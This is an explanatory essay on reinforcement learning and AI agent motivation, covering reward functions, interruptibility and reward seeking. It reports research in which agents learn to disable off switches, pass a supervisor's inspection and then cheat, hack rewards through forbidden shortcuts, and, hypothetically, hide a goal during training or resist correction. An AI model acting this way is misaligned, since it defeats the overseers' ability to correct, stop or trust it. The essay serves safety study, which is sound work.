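The philosopher Michael Slote had already linked reinforcement to egoism in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism* (1964). Psychological egoism is the claim that people ultimately want only their own good, unlike ethical egoism, which is a claim about how they should act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, most philosophers reject psychological egoism, but it is a background assumption in fields such as economics.

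Slote drew on learning theorists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner. In their theories, people start with a few basically selfish drives, such as hunger, thirst and sex, and reinforcement builds every other motive from these. The later motives lack *functional autonomy*, meaning that they cannot become independent of the drives that produced them. If this is correct, Slote argued, psychological egoism may well have a basis in fact.

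One reply is that motives do become independent. Suppose a boy visits an elderly neighbor because she gives him cake. She stops baking, but he keeps visiting for years because he has come to care about her. A defender of Slote could answer that something else now rewards him, perhaps her smile. This is hard to rule out, since some reward accompanies almost any lasting motive.

In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) offers a reply that works even if the boy's concern still depends on reward. Garson distinguishes what a desire is about from what sustains it. *Inferential hedonism* holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and want other things because they believe those things will bring pleasure or prevent pain. *Reinforcement hedonism* holds that people can want anything for its own sake, including another person's welfare, but that such a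 desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure. The pleasure of imagining the desire fulfilled can be enough, so someone can want world peace for a lifetime without ever getting it.

Suppose the neighbor falls ill, and the boy can take a pill that will make him believe she is well. The pill gives him what he wants if he wants only to feel good, but not if he wants her to be well. This is true even if pleasure is what kept him caring about her. So Slote's premises about the origin of motives don't establish egoism.

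Garson also finds an evolutionary argument against inferential hedonism convincing. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argue that parents who care directly about their children would look after them more reliably than parents who care only about their own pleasure. Parents of the second kind help a child only when they expect helping to feel better than not helping, and they could be wrong.

Reinforcement hedonism could be false. Garson says it would be threatened if dopamine caused both pleasure and learning, because pleasure itself would then reinforce nothing. Berridge's evidence that dopamine affects wanting more than it affects enjoyment also raises doubts about pleasure's role. But Garson's distinction doesn't depend on pleasure, since a reward can strengthen a desire for something other than the reward.

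For an artificial agent, functional autonomy can be trivial. Once developers stop training a network, its weights stop changing, so any motives it has persist without reward. If training continues with a different reward, the old motives may fade.

### Desires and reward functions

Butlin (2021), in *AI alignment and human reward*, asks whether people's values are their desires or their reward functions, because many researchers want AI systems to learn what people value and promote it. Butlin describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat some things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as good, and injury and illness count as bad. Ice cream, books and particular friendships are not part of the reward function, because people have to learn to value them.

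Butlin calls the reward function a person's "most fundamental values", because people learn their other values from it, and what they learn depends on their circumstances. But being the source of other values doesn't give it authority over them. Suppose Maria's closest friend is Ana. An AI that served Maria's reward function might replace Ana with someone whose company was equally rewarding. An AI that served Maria's desires wouldn't replace Ana, because Maria wants to be friends with her in particular.

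Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly on the reward function would be good for the person living it. The reward function does better on this test than one might expect. A high-reward life would probably include food, good relationships and little physical suffering. Psychologists also think that making progress in learning is rewarding, so such a life might include knowledge and skill. But there are several problems. The brain produces its own reward signals, so electrical stimulation might give a life a very high score. If pleasure is reward, a life in the experience machine would score highly too. And people may have several reward functions if their brains use several learning systems, or none if their brains don't learn in this way.

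In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes that reward signals are evidence of "basic value", meaning what the mind is trying to achieve, just as light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, although no new reward signal has arrived. On this view, wireheading is like creating an optical illusion for oneself, and a rational agent would ignore the false signal.

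This explains how a person could learn from reward without wanting reward. But it works only if the signals are a good guide to the basic value. If the basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness, the person may never learn to eat healthily. An ordinary Q-learning agent also has no representation of anything beyond the signal, so its designer would have to add one.

A person's reward function is at least part of the person, but a trained AI agent's may be separate software that developers delete after training without changing what the agent does. It's therefore odd to call it the agent's most fundamental values. The reward function shows what the designers measured, but finding the agent's values, if it has any, requires looking at its choices and whatever produces them.

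### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals cannot be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. Many researchers had assumed that any goal could be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single number. For example, a designer might want a robot on a grid to keep moving in one direction, no matter which. If the robot's state is just its position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

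A simpler case of the same kind shows why. Suppose a robot grades Ann's essay and then Ben's. It may be strict or lenient, but it must treat them alike. The reward for each grade depends only on whose essay it is and how strictly the robot grades it. Whatever those rewards are:

(strict with Ann + strict with Ben) + (lenient with Ann + lenient with Ben) = (strict with Ann + lenient with Ben) + (lenient with Ann + strict with Ben)

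The left side is the total reward for the two fair policies, and the right side is the total for the two unfair ones. If both fair policies earned more than both unfair ones, the left side would be larger. But the two sides contain the same four rewards, so they are always equal.

The designer can solve this by including how the robot treated Ann in the state it uses to grade Ben, then rewarding it for treating them the same way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that use the same description of the state as the environment. Including all the relevant history in the state would remove many of these limits, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning becomes impractical.

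In another of their examples, which matters more for ethics, two policies differ only in a situation the agent never reaches, so they always earn the same reward. Suppose two care robots behave identically, except that one would steal medicine if left alone with the cabinet. If neither is ever left alone with it, any reward based on what they actually do will be the same for both.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some with no suitable reward in nearly every setting. They also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so a designer needs to know where the agent will operate. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the analysis to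 tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent is able to do as well as what it does.

### Keeping several rewards separate

In *Reward is Enough*, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind argued that maximizing reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence. Their example was an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and might learn to use tools, persuade people and run a company in order to collect more. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that such an agent sounds dangerous, and that a single (scalar) reward is the wrong design. They want agents to receive a list of rewards, one for each objective.

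One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can exclude a sensible compromise. Suppose a factory robot can follow three plans:

| Plan | Safety | Output | Sum with 30% weight on safety | Sum with 50% | Sum with 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reckless | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The balanced plan never wins, whatever the weights, because one of the other plans always scores at least 5. An agent that ranked each plan by its lower score would choose the balanced one.

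This argument counts against adding up weighted scores, but a designer can use a single reward without doing that. For example, the robot's only reward could be the lower of its two scores, given at the end of the task. Vamplew and colleagues also point to lexicographic preferences, such as putting safety first and considering output only when two plans are equally safe. No single number can represent this ordering if both scores can vary continuously. But with a finite number of plans, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking.

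Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can show people what it gave up and adjust when their priorities change. It can also notice an unfamiliar conflict that a single total would hide. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, for example, an agent that has never had to weigh animal safety against production could ask a person what to do, or shut down safely. But as Roff had objected, an agent with several objectives still needs a principled way to choose between them.

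### Voting between moral theories

The agent in Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021) has a *credence* in each of several moral theories, meaning a probability that the theory is right. Each theory scores the available actions. If the agent multiplied these scores by the credences and added them up, a theory's influence would depend on its units. Measuring harm in units a million times smaller would give a theory a million times the influence. Ecoffet and Lehman wanted influence to depend only on credence, so they combined the theories by voting.

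In *Nash voting*, each theory gets a budget of votes and learns to use it strategically. In a single trolley problem, each theory put all its votes on its top-ranked action, so the theory with the higher credence won, however many people the trolley was heading for. In one version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley toward two people, or do nothing. The push ranked first under utilitarianism, doing nothing ranked first under deontology, and diverting the trolley ranked second under both. With minor exceptions, Nash voting never chose this compromise.

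*Variance voting* prevents strategic voting by dividing each theory's scores by how much they typically vary. It did choose the compromise when the two credences were similar. Its weakness is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, and ten people are on the track. Ecoffet and Lehman's utilitarian theory gives −1 to diverting the trolley toward one person and −10 to doing nothing. Their deontological theory gives −1 and 0. They then add a "doomsday" option, which scores −300 and −10. If this is the only dilemma the agent faces, the theories' weighted preferences between the first two options are:

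| Options | Utilitarian preference for diverting | Deontological preference for doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert or do nothing | 1.20 | 0.80 | Divert |
| The same, plus doomsday | 0.04 | 0.09 | Do nothing |

Doomsday widens the range of the utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and ten almost disappears. The researchers link such flaws to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A new algorithm may therefore only replace one flaw with another.

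These agents show that reinforcement learning can give weight to deontology as well as utilitarianism. But once the variances stabilize, variance voting is mathematically equivalent to learning from a single reward that is a weighted sum of the theories' scores.

### Training for virtue

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should aim for stable character instead, because rules written in advance fail in unclear or changing situations, and a single reward hides moral trade-offs and encourages agents to exploit it. They define virtues as dispositions of the policy that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. To test for honesty, for example, researchers could change the rewards after training so that lying benefits the agent, or give it a new partner, and see whether it stays honest.

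Under their program, agents would learn from imperfect examples of good conduct by people or other agents and keep separate rewards for different values. A penalty would hold the agents' behavior close to that of a model of virtue. Researchers would also draw on a wider range of ethical traditions, including Daoism, whose idea of *wu-wei* might favor actions with small, reversible effects.

The penalty comes from earlier work on "affinity-based" reinforcement learning, which trained an agent in a setting inspired by *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector. The agent maximizes:

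expected reward − λ × squared distance from the model of virtue

Here λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance measures how far the agent's probability of choosing each action is from the model's. Suppose the model inspector is honest 90% of the time, and a dishonest act earns a bribe worth 1. With λ = 5, the best policy is to be honest 80% of the time. If the bribe doubles, this falls to 70%. With λ = 50, the figures are 89% for the original bribe and 88% for the doubled one. Under a stronger penalty, it takes a larger bribe to make the agent equally dishonest, but a large enough bribe still does so, which is not what most people mean by an honest character.

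If training stops before the bribe doubles, the inspector may stay as honest as before. The formula can't be used to predict whether it will, because rewards during training don't determine how it acts in situations that never came up. Ghasemi and Crowley's proposed tests, which they have not yet run, therefore matter more than their definition of virtue.

Ghasemi and Crowley also sketch a system that combines moral theories. A filter first blocks actions that break non-negotiable rules. A second component then decides whether the situation calls for a policy trained for virtue or one trained for good outcomes. That component would learn from social interaction which policy to use, so something has to score its choices. They ask whether any such design can avoid turning all its ethical guidance back into a single reward, and suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement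 learning itself.

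## Different algorithms under the same reward

Researchers can test whether the reward alone determines how an agent behaves by keeping the task and the reward fixed and changing only the learning rule. If it did, agents trained with different rules would behave the same way. The clearest tests date from 2021 or earlier and use very small simulated worlds.

### Two routes past a cliff

In a standard textbook example, an agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right one, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step brings a reward of −1, but stepping onto a cliff square brings −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Future rewards are not discounted. To keep exploring, the agent moves at random on 10% of its steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

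The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. A detour through the top row takes 17. A Q-learning agent learns the route along the edge, while an agent trained with Sarsa, a similar value-based method, learns the detour.

Both methods move the old estimate Q(s, a) part of the way toward a target, but the targets differ:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

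The name Sarsa comes from the sequence the rule uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the agent is about to step onto a square at the edge. From there, the best move leads to the goal with a total reward of −5. Stepping off the cliff leads to a total of about −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for walking the route again. The Q-learning target uses only the best move, so it is −1 + (−5) = −6. Under Sarsa, the agent's next action is a step off the cliff 2.5% of the time, because 10% of its moves are random and one in four of those goes that way. If the other moves lead to a total of about −5, the average Sarsa target is −1 + 0.975 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−113), or about −8.7.

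The difference of about 2.7 recurs at each of the ten edge squares, so the Sarsa agent estimates that the edge path loses about 27 more reward than its length alone would account for. That is much more than the detour loses by being four steps longer. The Q-learning agent's values are correct for an agent that never stumbles, but it does stumble, so it falls on roughly one trip in five and earns less reward during training than the Sarsa agent.

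Both agents have the same reward, but the Sarsa agent looks cautious because of its own random moves. If the designer gradually reduces those moves to zero, both agents end up walking along the edge. If the designer stops the learning and the random moves at the same time, the Q-learning agent walks the edge safely, while the Sarsa agent keeps making a detour it no longer needs.

### Learning from being interrupted

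The feature that sends a Q-learning agent over the cliff can also make it easier to control. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to stop a robot repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Their example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives no reward. If the robot counts these interruptions, an attempt to fetch a box is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors even though the designer wanted it to fetch boxes. It might also learn to disable its off switch to get more reward.

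Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior, as if the agent had chosen to stop. A Q-learning agent then has no reason to avoid interruptions. Its update target uses the value of the best next action, even when the operator forces a different one, so it learns what each situation would be worth if nobody interfered. The Sarsa target uses the value of the forced action, so a Sarsa agent learns that situations leading to interruptions are worth less.

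The proof uses a world of two rooms and a discount factor of 0.5. Staying in the first room earns 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. Going to the second room can earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, but there an operator can force the agent to take an action that earns nothing. If the operator does this at least half the time, going is worth at most 1.75, with 1 from the first step, 0.25 from the second and no more than 0.5 from all later steps. The Sarsa agent learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it, while the Q-learning agent learns to go to the second.

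*Safe-Sarsa* removes the difference with a small change to the target, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced. The agent still takes the forced action, but its value estimates no longer reflect the interruption.

The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. An operator therefore can't interrupt with certainty from the start, because if the operator always stops the agent at the door, it never learns what is outside. The chance that an interruption takes effect has to rise slowly toward 1. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, such as policy gradients, can easily be made safe in the same way.

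Being indifferent to interruptions is also a weaker safeguard than accepting them. If a Q-learning robot accidentally breaks its off switch while fetching a box, its learned values give it no reason to be more careful next time.

### Off switches and whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) compares Rainbow, a value-based method descended from Q-learning, with A2C, an actor-critic method. Both use neural networks. In one task, an interruption could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first took a detour to press a button that disabled interruptions. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not.

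Rainbow's result depended on which move the program recorded after an interruption. When the interruption changed the agent's move from "left" to "up", Rainbow had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", the interruption would have looked like a consequence of moving left, and the agent could have learned to avoid it.

In another task, an agent earned 50 points for reaching some gold and could earn 5 on the way by drinking whisky, after which 90% of its moves were random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it calculated values as if it would still walk straight to the gold. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update with a Sarsa update, the agent avoided the whisky. This is a cleaner comparison than Rainbow against A2C, which also differ in how they explore and store experience.

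The families of methods also differed when the best strategy was to be unpredictable. In one room, an adversary hid a reward in whichever of two boxes the agent seemed less likely to choose. A2C learned to choose at random. Rainbow, which normally takes its highest-valued action, learned to walk into a wall until one of its random exploratory moves carried it left or right. This stopped working well once only 1% of its moves were random.

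But in four other tasks, A2C and Rainbow failed in the same way. For example, both took a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor was present, and both steered a boat back and forth over one marker instead of completing laps. In these tasks, neither the visible reward nor the algorithm gave the agent a reason to behave as intended.

### Changing what the agent does

One explanation for the whisky result was that Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning it learns the value of the agent's actual behavior, while Q-learning is *off-policy* and learns the value of the best behavior. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction doesn't predict how agents respond to being overridden. A programmer can extend Sarsa to handle overrides in two ways. *Empirical Sarsa* learns from the action that was carried out, while *Virtual Sarsa* learns from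 an action the agent's policy would have chosen. Both are on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same values as Q-learning.

They also tested *evolution strategies*, which try many variations of a whole policy and move toward those with higher total reward. This method uses no information about individual steps, so it can pick up any connection between the policy and the reward, including one that runs through an overseer.

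In their main experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. The reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit in either setting:

| Setting | Reward for completing the task | Reward for exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first checked what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. The best honest policy was to complete the task in both settings, which would earn 2. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The table also gives the algorithms' results on the off-switch task and on a smaller version of the whisky task.

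| Algorithm | Policy in the main experiment | Reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality and would exploit the flaw in both settings | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Same as Q-learning | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation and exploits the flaw | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw there, but would behave honestly in simulation | 3 | Yes | No |

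Q-learning repeatedly tried to exploit the flaw and got caught. Empirical Sarsa learned that reality led to an abort, so it went where nobody was checking. Only evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which was to pass the inspection and then cheat. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here, despite earning the least, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

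None of the four algorithms both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. An agent that accounts for changes to its actions will protect itself from both drunkenness and its operator, while an agent that ignores them will do neither. The designer can get both good results by choosing what to record, but has to know in advance which changes the agent should resist. If the program records the move the drunken agent intended, stumbling becomes part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent would learn to avoid the whisky.

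Langlois and Everitt did not test policy-gradient methods like those used for language models, but the formula suggests how they would behave. Runs in which the operator stops the agent earn less, so training favors earlier actions that prevent this, such as disabling the switch. A2C learned to do this. Learning to pass the inspection should be harder, because an update changes only the probabilities of actions taken in that run, and a run in reality contains no simulated actions. But a neural network uses the same parameters in both settings, so training in one could still change its behavior in the other.

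### Influence over future inputs

An agent with a discount factor of 0 should ignore everything after the next reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that other parts of the training procedure can make it take later rewards into account anyway. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks or by making their audience easier to predict. Their designers usually want only the first.

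In their test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward. Here, unusually, cooperation is the undesirable result. It stands for an agent that gives up reward now to influence its own future situation, although its designers set it to consider only the present. The discount factor was 0 for every agent, but their conduct differed:

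| Training procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Almost always defected, as intended |
| Policy gradient with population-based training | Often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection |
| Policy gradient, with a second policy gradient on top that maximized reward over several steps | Cooperated when it counted more than one step |
| Q-learning | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, after a special start |

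*Population-based training* runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own updates favor defection, but selection favors cooperators, because a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. A learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once, then −0.5 per step.

Q-learning cooperated for a different reason. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that seldom changes its move mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, or cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In some runs, this kept its estimates of the two moves' values almost equal, and the agent went on cooperating. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and started it as if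 it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw came back more often. The goal was accurate prediction, with or without population-based training. Adding this training made the predictions more accurate, but people's interests also changed faster and further.

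As a remedy, the researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifices benefited the next one to arrive. This made cooperation rare in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. Moving the learners did not help in the news service.

These results are a warning for safety methods that rely on a short horizon, such as the one Farquhar and colleagues proposed. A developer who trains several short-sighted agents and keeps the one with the highest total reward applies a crude form of the same selection.

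### Comparisons in language models

In each of these older experiments, the learning procedure produced a disposition that nobody had written into the reward, such as avoiding a cliff edge or behaving well only under inspection. The environments were small enough for researchers to prove what some of the algorithms would learn, or to train them many times. Pretrained language models are very different learners, and few studies seem to have compared how they behave after value-based and policy-gradient training.

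Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come close to testing different algorithms under the same reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of four of the 2017 gridworlds. On two of these tasks, they compared two policy-gradient methods, GRPO and GiGPO. GiGPO also compares different actions taken from the same situation to credit each step more precisely. Both methods led to the same conduct.

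One of these was the task with the forbidden shortcut. In two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, the visible reward reached about 25, but the score was only about 10 after including the penalties an absent supervisor would have imposed. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap. In the other task, the smaller models learned to walk into water, which ended the game. Each step reduced the reward by 1, so dying quickly lost less reward than wandering around without finding the goal.

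Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, since a competent model finds a rewarding strategy at once and stops looking for others. This explanation fits the boat race, where their models went back and forth over one marker for a reward of about 22, although completing laps could have earned roughly twice as much. It fits the shortcut less well, because the shortcut earns more when the supervisor is away, so an agent that had tried every route would still take it.

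*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a clearer example of how much a model's starting habits matter. The researchers studied whether models give up a familiar action once it starts to fail. Reinforcement learning generally moved the models toward the best policy, so they switched more when switching helped and less when it didn't. But when the training text contained few examples of switching, reinforcement learning made switching even rarer, so two models with the same reward and algorithm could end up with opposite habits.

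*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) changes the update itself. The researchers first trained a model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. Restricting reinforcement learning to those directions substantially delayed reward hacking. This is evidence that the update matters as well as the reward, though the clean examples also gave the model information that the reward lacked.

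*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues instead that reward hacking inevitably results from compressing complex human values into a simple score and optimizing it, rather than from an error in the algorithm. The gridworld results partly support this view, since four quite different algorithms all took the forbidden shortcut. But algorithms with the same reward handled the off switch differently, so the results don't support it for every kind of misconduct.

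In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train language models with billions of parameters and found less reward hacking than with standard reinforcement learning. Yet in Langlois and Everitt's earlier experiment, evolution strategies were the only method that learned to deceive the supervisor. Both findings could be right, since a method might be slow to exploit a flawed score but still good at learning what an inspector rewards. Researchers could check this by training copies of one language model with evolution strategies and with GRPO, under an overseer that tests each model in simulation before letting it act.

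## Whether training on reward makes agents seek reward

The agents that Langlois and Everitt trained with evolution strategies passed an inspection and cheated afterwards, but they had no concept of an inspector. A language model could do this on purpose. Its training data includes text about AI training, so it may infer that an automated grader is scoring its answers and then write whatever it expects to score well.

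*Reward seeking* means choosing actions because of beliefs about what earns reward. Researchers disagree about whether training on reward tends to produce it. A reward seeker's good behavior in tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave when it thinks nobody is checking.

### Hacking without seeking

An agent *hacks* its reward when it gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend, whatever its reason for taking them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that an agent can hack without seeking and seek without hacking. (Alexander Meinke works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.) The note gives an example of each combination:

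| | Does not think about reward | Works out what earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaves as intended** | A model solves a coding problem without considering its score | A model sees that it could rig the tests, expects a grader to catch this, and solves the problem properly |
| **Hacks its reward** | A boat in a racing game spins around collecting points | A model concludes that rigging the tests will earn more reward, and does so |

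The two well-behaved models produce the same program. But if both learn that nobody will check for rigged tests, the one that seeks a high score loses its reason to do the work properly, while the one that never thought about its score has no reason to change. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes real agents that combine seeking and hacking. They cheat on automated tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader.

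A *terminal* reward seeker pursues reward, or the grader's approval, for its own sake, while an *instrumental* reward seeker pursues it as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from changing it. Suppose a model has the goal of promoting one company's products. It might hide this goal during training, because a low score would lead to an update that weakens the goal. After training, it can start recommending the products. A terminal reward seeker has no such hidden goal, but it might keep looking for graders to please, or even try wireheading.

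### Why reward need not become the goal

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents are not, in general, trying to get reward. His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, in which the return only affects how far each update moves the agent's parameters. The agent doesn't have to observe the return, predict it or know that it exists. A high return strengthens the computations that led to the action. If a delivery robot gets a high return after heading for a door, training strengthens its tendency to head for doors. Training would strengthen a desire for reward only if some thought like "this will get me reward" had already helped to choose the action.

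One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would imply that evolution, which selected for passing on genes, produced animals that want to pass on their genes. But people mostly want other things, such as food and company. Selection for reward is also selection for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the robot's door is the only red object in the building, training equally favors a robot that likes red things and one that likes reward.

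Turner also expected many capable agents to avoid tampering with their rewards. A robot that cares about delivering parcels might understand that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button instead. It would then deliver fewer parcels, so it has a reason not to press the button.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about a future brain-like AI that plans ahead and learns its values from prediction errors. Such an agent judges a plan by the values it has already learned for the things the plan involves, even if it knows the plan would bring a different amount of reward. In Byrnes's example, someone who has read about cocaine can be sure that it causes intense feelings and still not be drawn to it, because reading about a reward barely changes its learned value.

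Suppose a care robot gets a reward of 1 whenever a patient's "satisfied" button is pressed. Making a patient comfortable takes effort, which subtracts 0.3, so the robot values it at 0.7. The robot can predict that pressing the button itself would earn the full reward, but it has never done so and its learned value for pressing is 0, so it keeps looking after patients. If it then accidentally presses the button twice, with a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pressing rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75. That is higher than 0.7, so the robot prefers pressing the button from then on.

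Byrnes expects a brain-like agent to want more reward if everything else is equal, but probably not to want it regardless of what it would have to give up, because the agent will have learned to value other things too.

### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

Byrnes develops this problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Learning from prediction errors keeps pushing an agent's desires to match its reward more closely, including any mistakes in the reward. An obvious remedy is to stop updating the desires at some point while the agent goes on learning facts. The care robot would then keep its desire for comfortable patients, no matter how often it bumped into the button.

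Byrnes thinks this remedy creates new problems. One is that the agent's lasting desires would depend on what it happened to learn first. For example, a robot that started on a ward where everyone wanted quiet might permanently value silence.

A more serious problem is that concepts such as comfort are fuzzy, and an agent has to extend them to new situations. Suppose a patient refuses a sedating painkiller so that she can be alert when her son visits. A nurse who had never faced this choice could imagine both outcomes and notice how each one felt. The robot has only its fixed concept of comfort, which might favor sedating her.

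On this view, reward hacking and *goal misgeneralization* are opposite failures. In reward hacking, the agent's desires keep changing to fit the reward, and the changes make them worse. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps a desire that worked in training after it has stopped being appropriate.

Stopping all the updates early also fails if the agent learns the bad desire first. "Don't get caught misleading people" may be as simple to learn as "don't mislead people". An agent might even learn the first sooner, because people get annoyed when they notice they have been misled.

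Byrnes therefore considers stopping only some updates, as people seem to do. In Byrnes's account, people learn compassion from others who are physically present, and they don't unlearn it each time they get away with harming someone who is absent. An agent could also protect its own desires, much as a person refuses cigarettes to avoid becoming addicted. This would help if the agent's desires were good, but it would let an agent with bad desires resist correction. Byrnes does not claim to have a solution.

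### Why an agent might track its grader

Turner's argument is weaker for a language model than for the care robot, because a language model's pretraining includes text about rewards and graders. The model can therefore think about them from the start of reinforcement learning. If such a thought helps it write a high-scoring answer, training strengthens the thought like any other. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original reply to this concern had overlooked pretraining, and said the question was empirical.

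Thinking about the grader also helps in more situations than a narrow habit does. Suppose a model trains on three equally common kinds of task, where one grader rewards short answers, another rewards polite answers and the third rewards programs that pass tests. A habit of writing briefly helps with a third of the tasks, while working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them.

If every grader rewards exactly what the user wants, a model scores equally well by working out what the user wants or what the grader rewards. But if graders and users disagree on 5% of tasks, a model that follows users loses reward on those tasks, so training favors following the grader. Perfect graders would remove this pressure, but training with them still wouldn't eliminate a reward seeker, because it would score as well as a model that cared about users.

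*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that reward seeking is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning. A model that secretly wants to promote a product has to work out that pleasing the grader will help, while a model that wants reward can just try to please the grader. Redwood thinks the same considerations make several related goals plausible, such as influence over how the AI behaves after release.

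*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) is about more advanced agents that plan and have to learn what their goal is. Suppose designers send a robot a 1 every evening that the floor is clean. The robot could infer that its goal is a clean floor, or that its goal is for the 1 to be sent. Both ideas fit every reward, so even a thousand evenings give it no new evidence for one over the other.

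Cohen and colleagues argue that "no observation can refute" the idea that the signal is the goal. If the robot fakes the signal when the floor is dirty, for example, a 1 still arrives, as that idea predicts. A robot that remains unsure whether its goal is the signal or a clean floor has reason to pursue both, by cleaning the floor and making sure that nobody can stop the 1 from arriving. But the argument depends on several assumptions, and it applies to agents that treat reward as information about their goal. Turner argues that policy-gradient training need not produce such agents.

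In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues from incentives that training can lead agents to treat safety rules as obstacles when breaking them earns more reward on average than following them, even after penalties.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

An agent can do what its training rewards while pursuing a different goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. This supports Turner's view, since training on reward gave the agent a goal that was neither the coin nor the reward.

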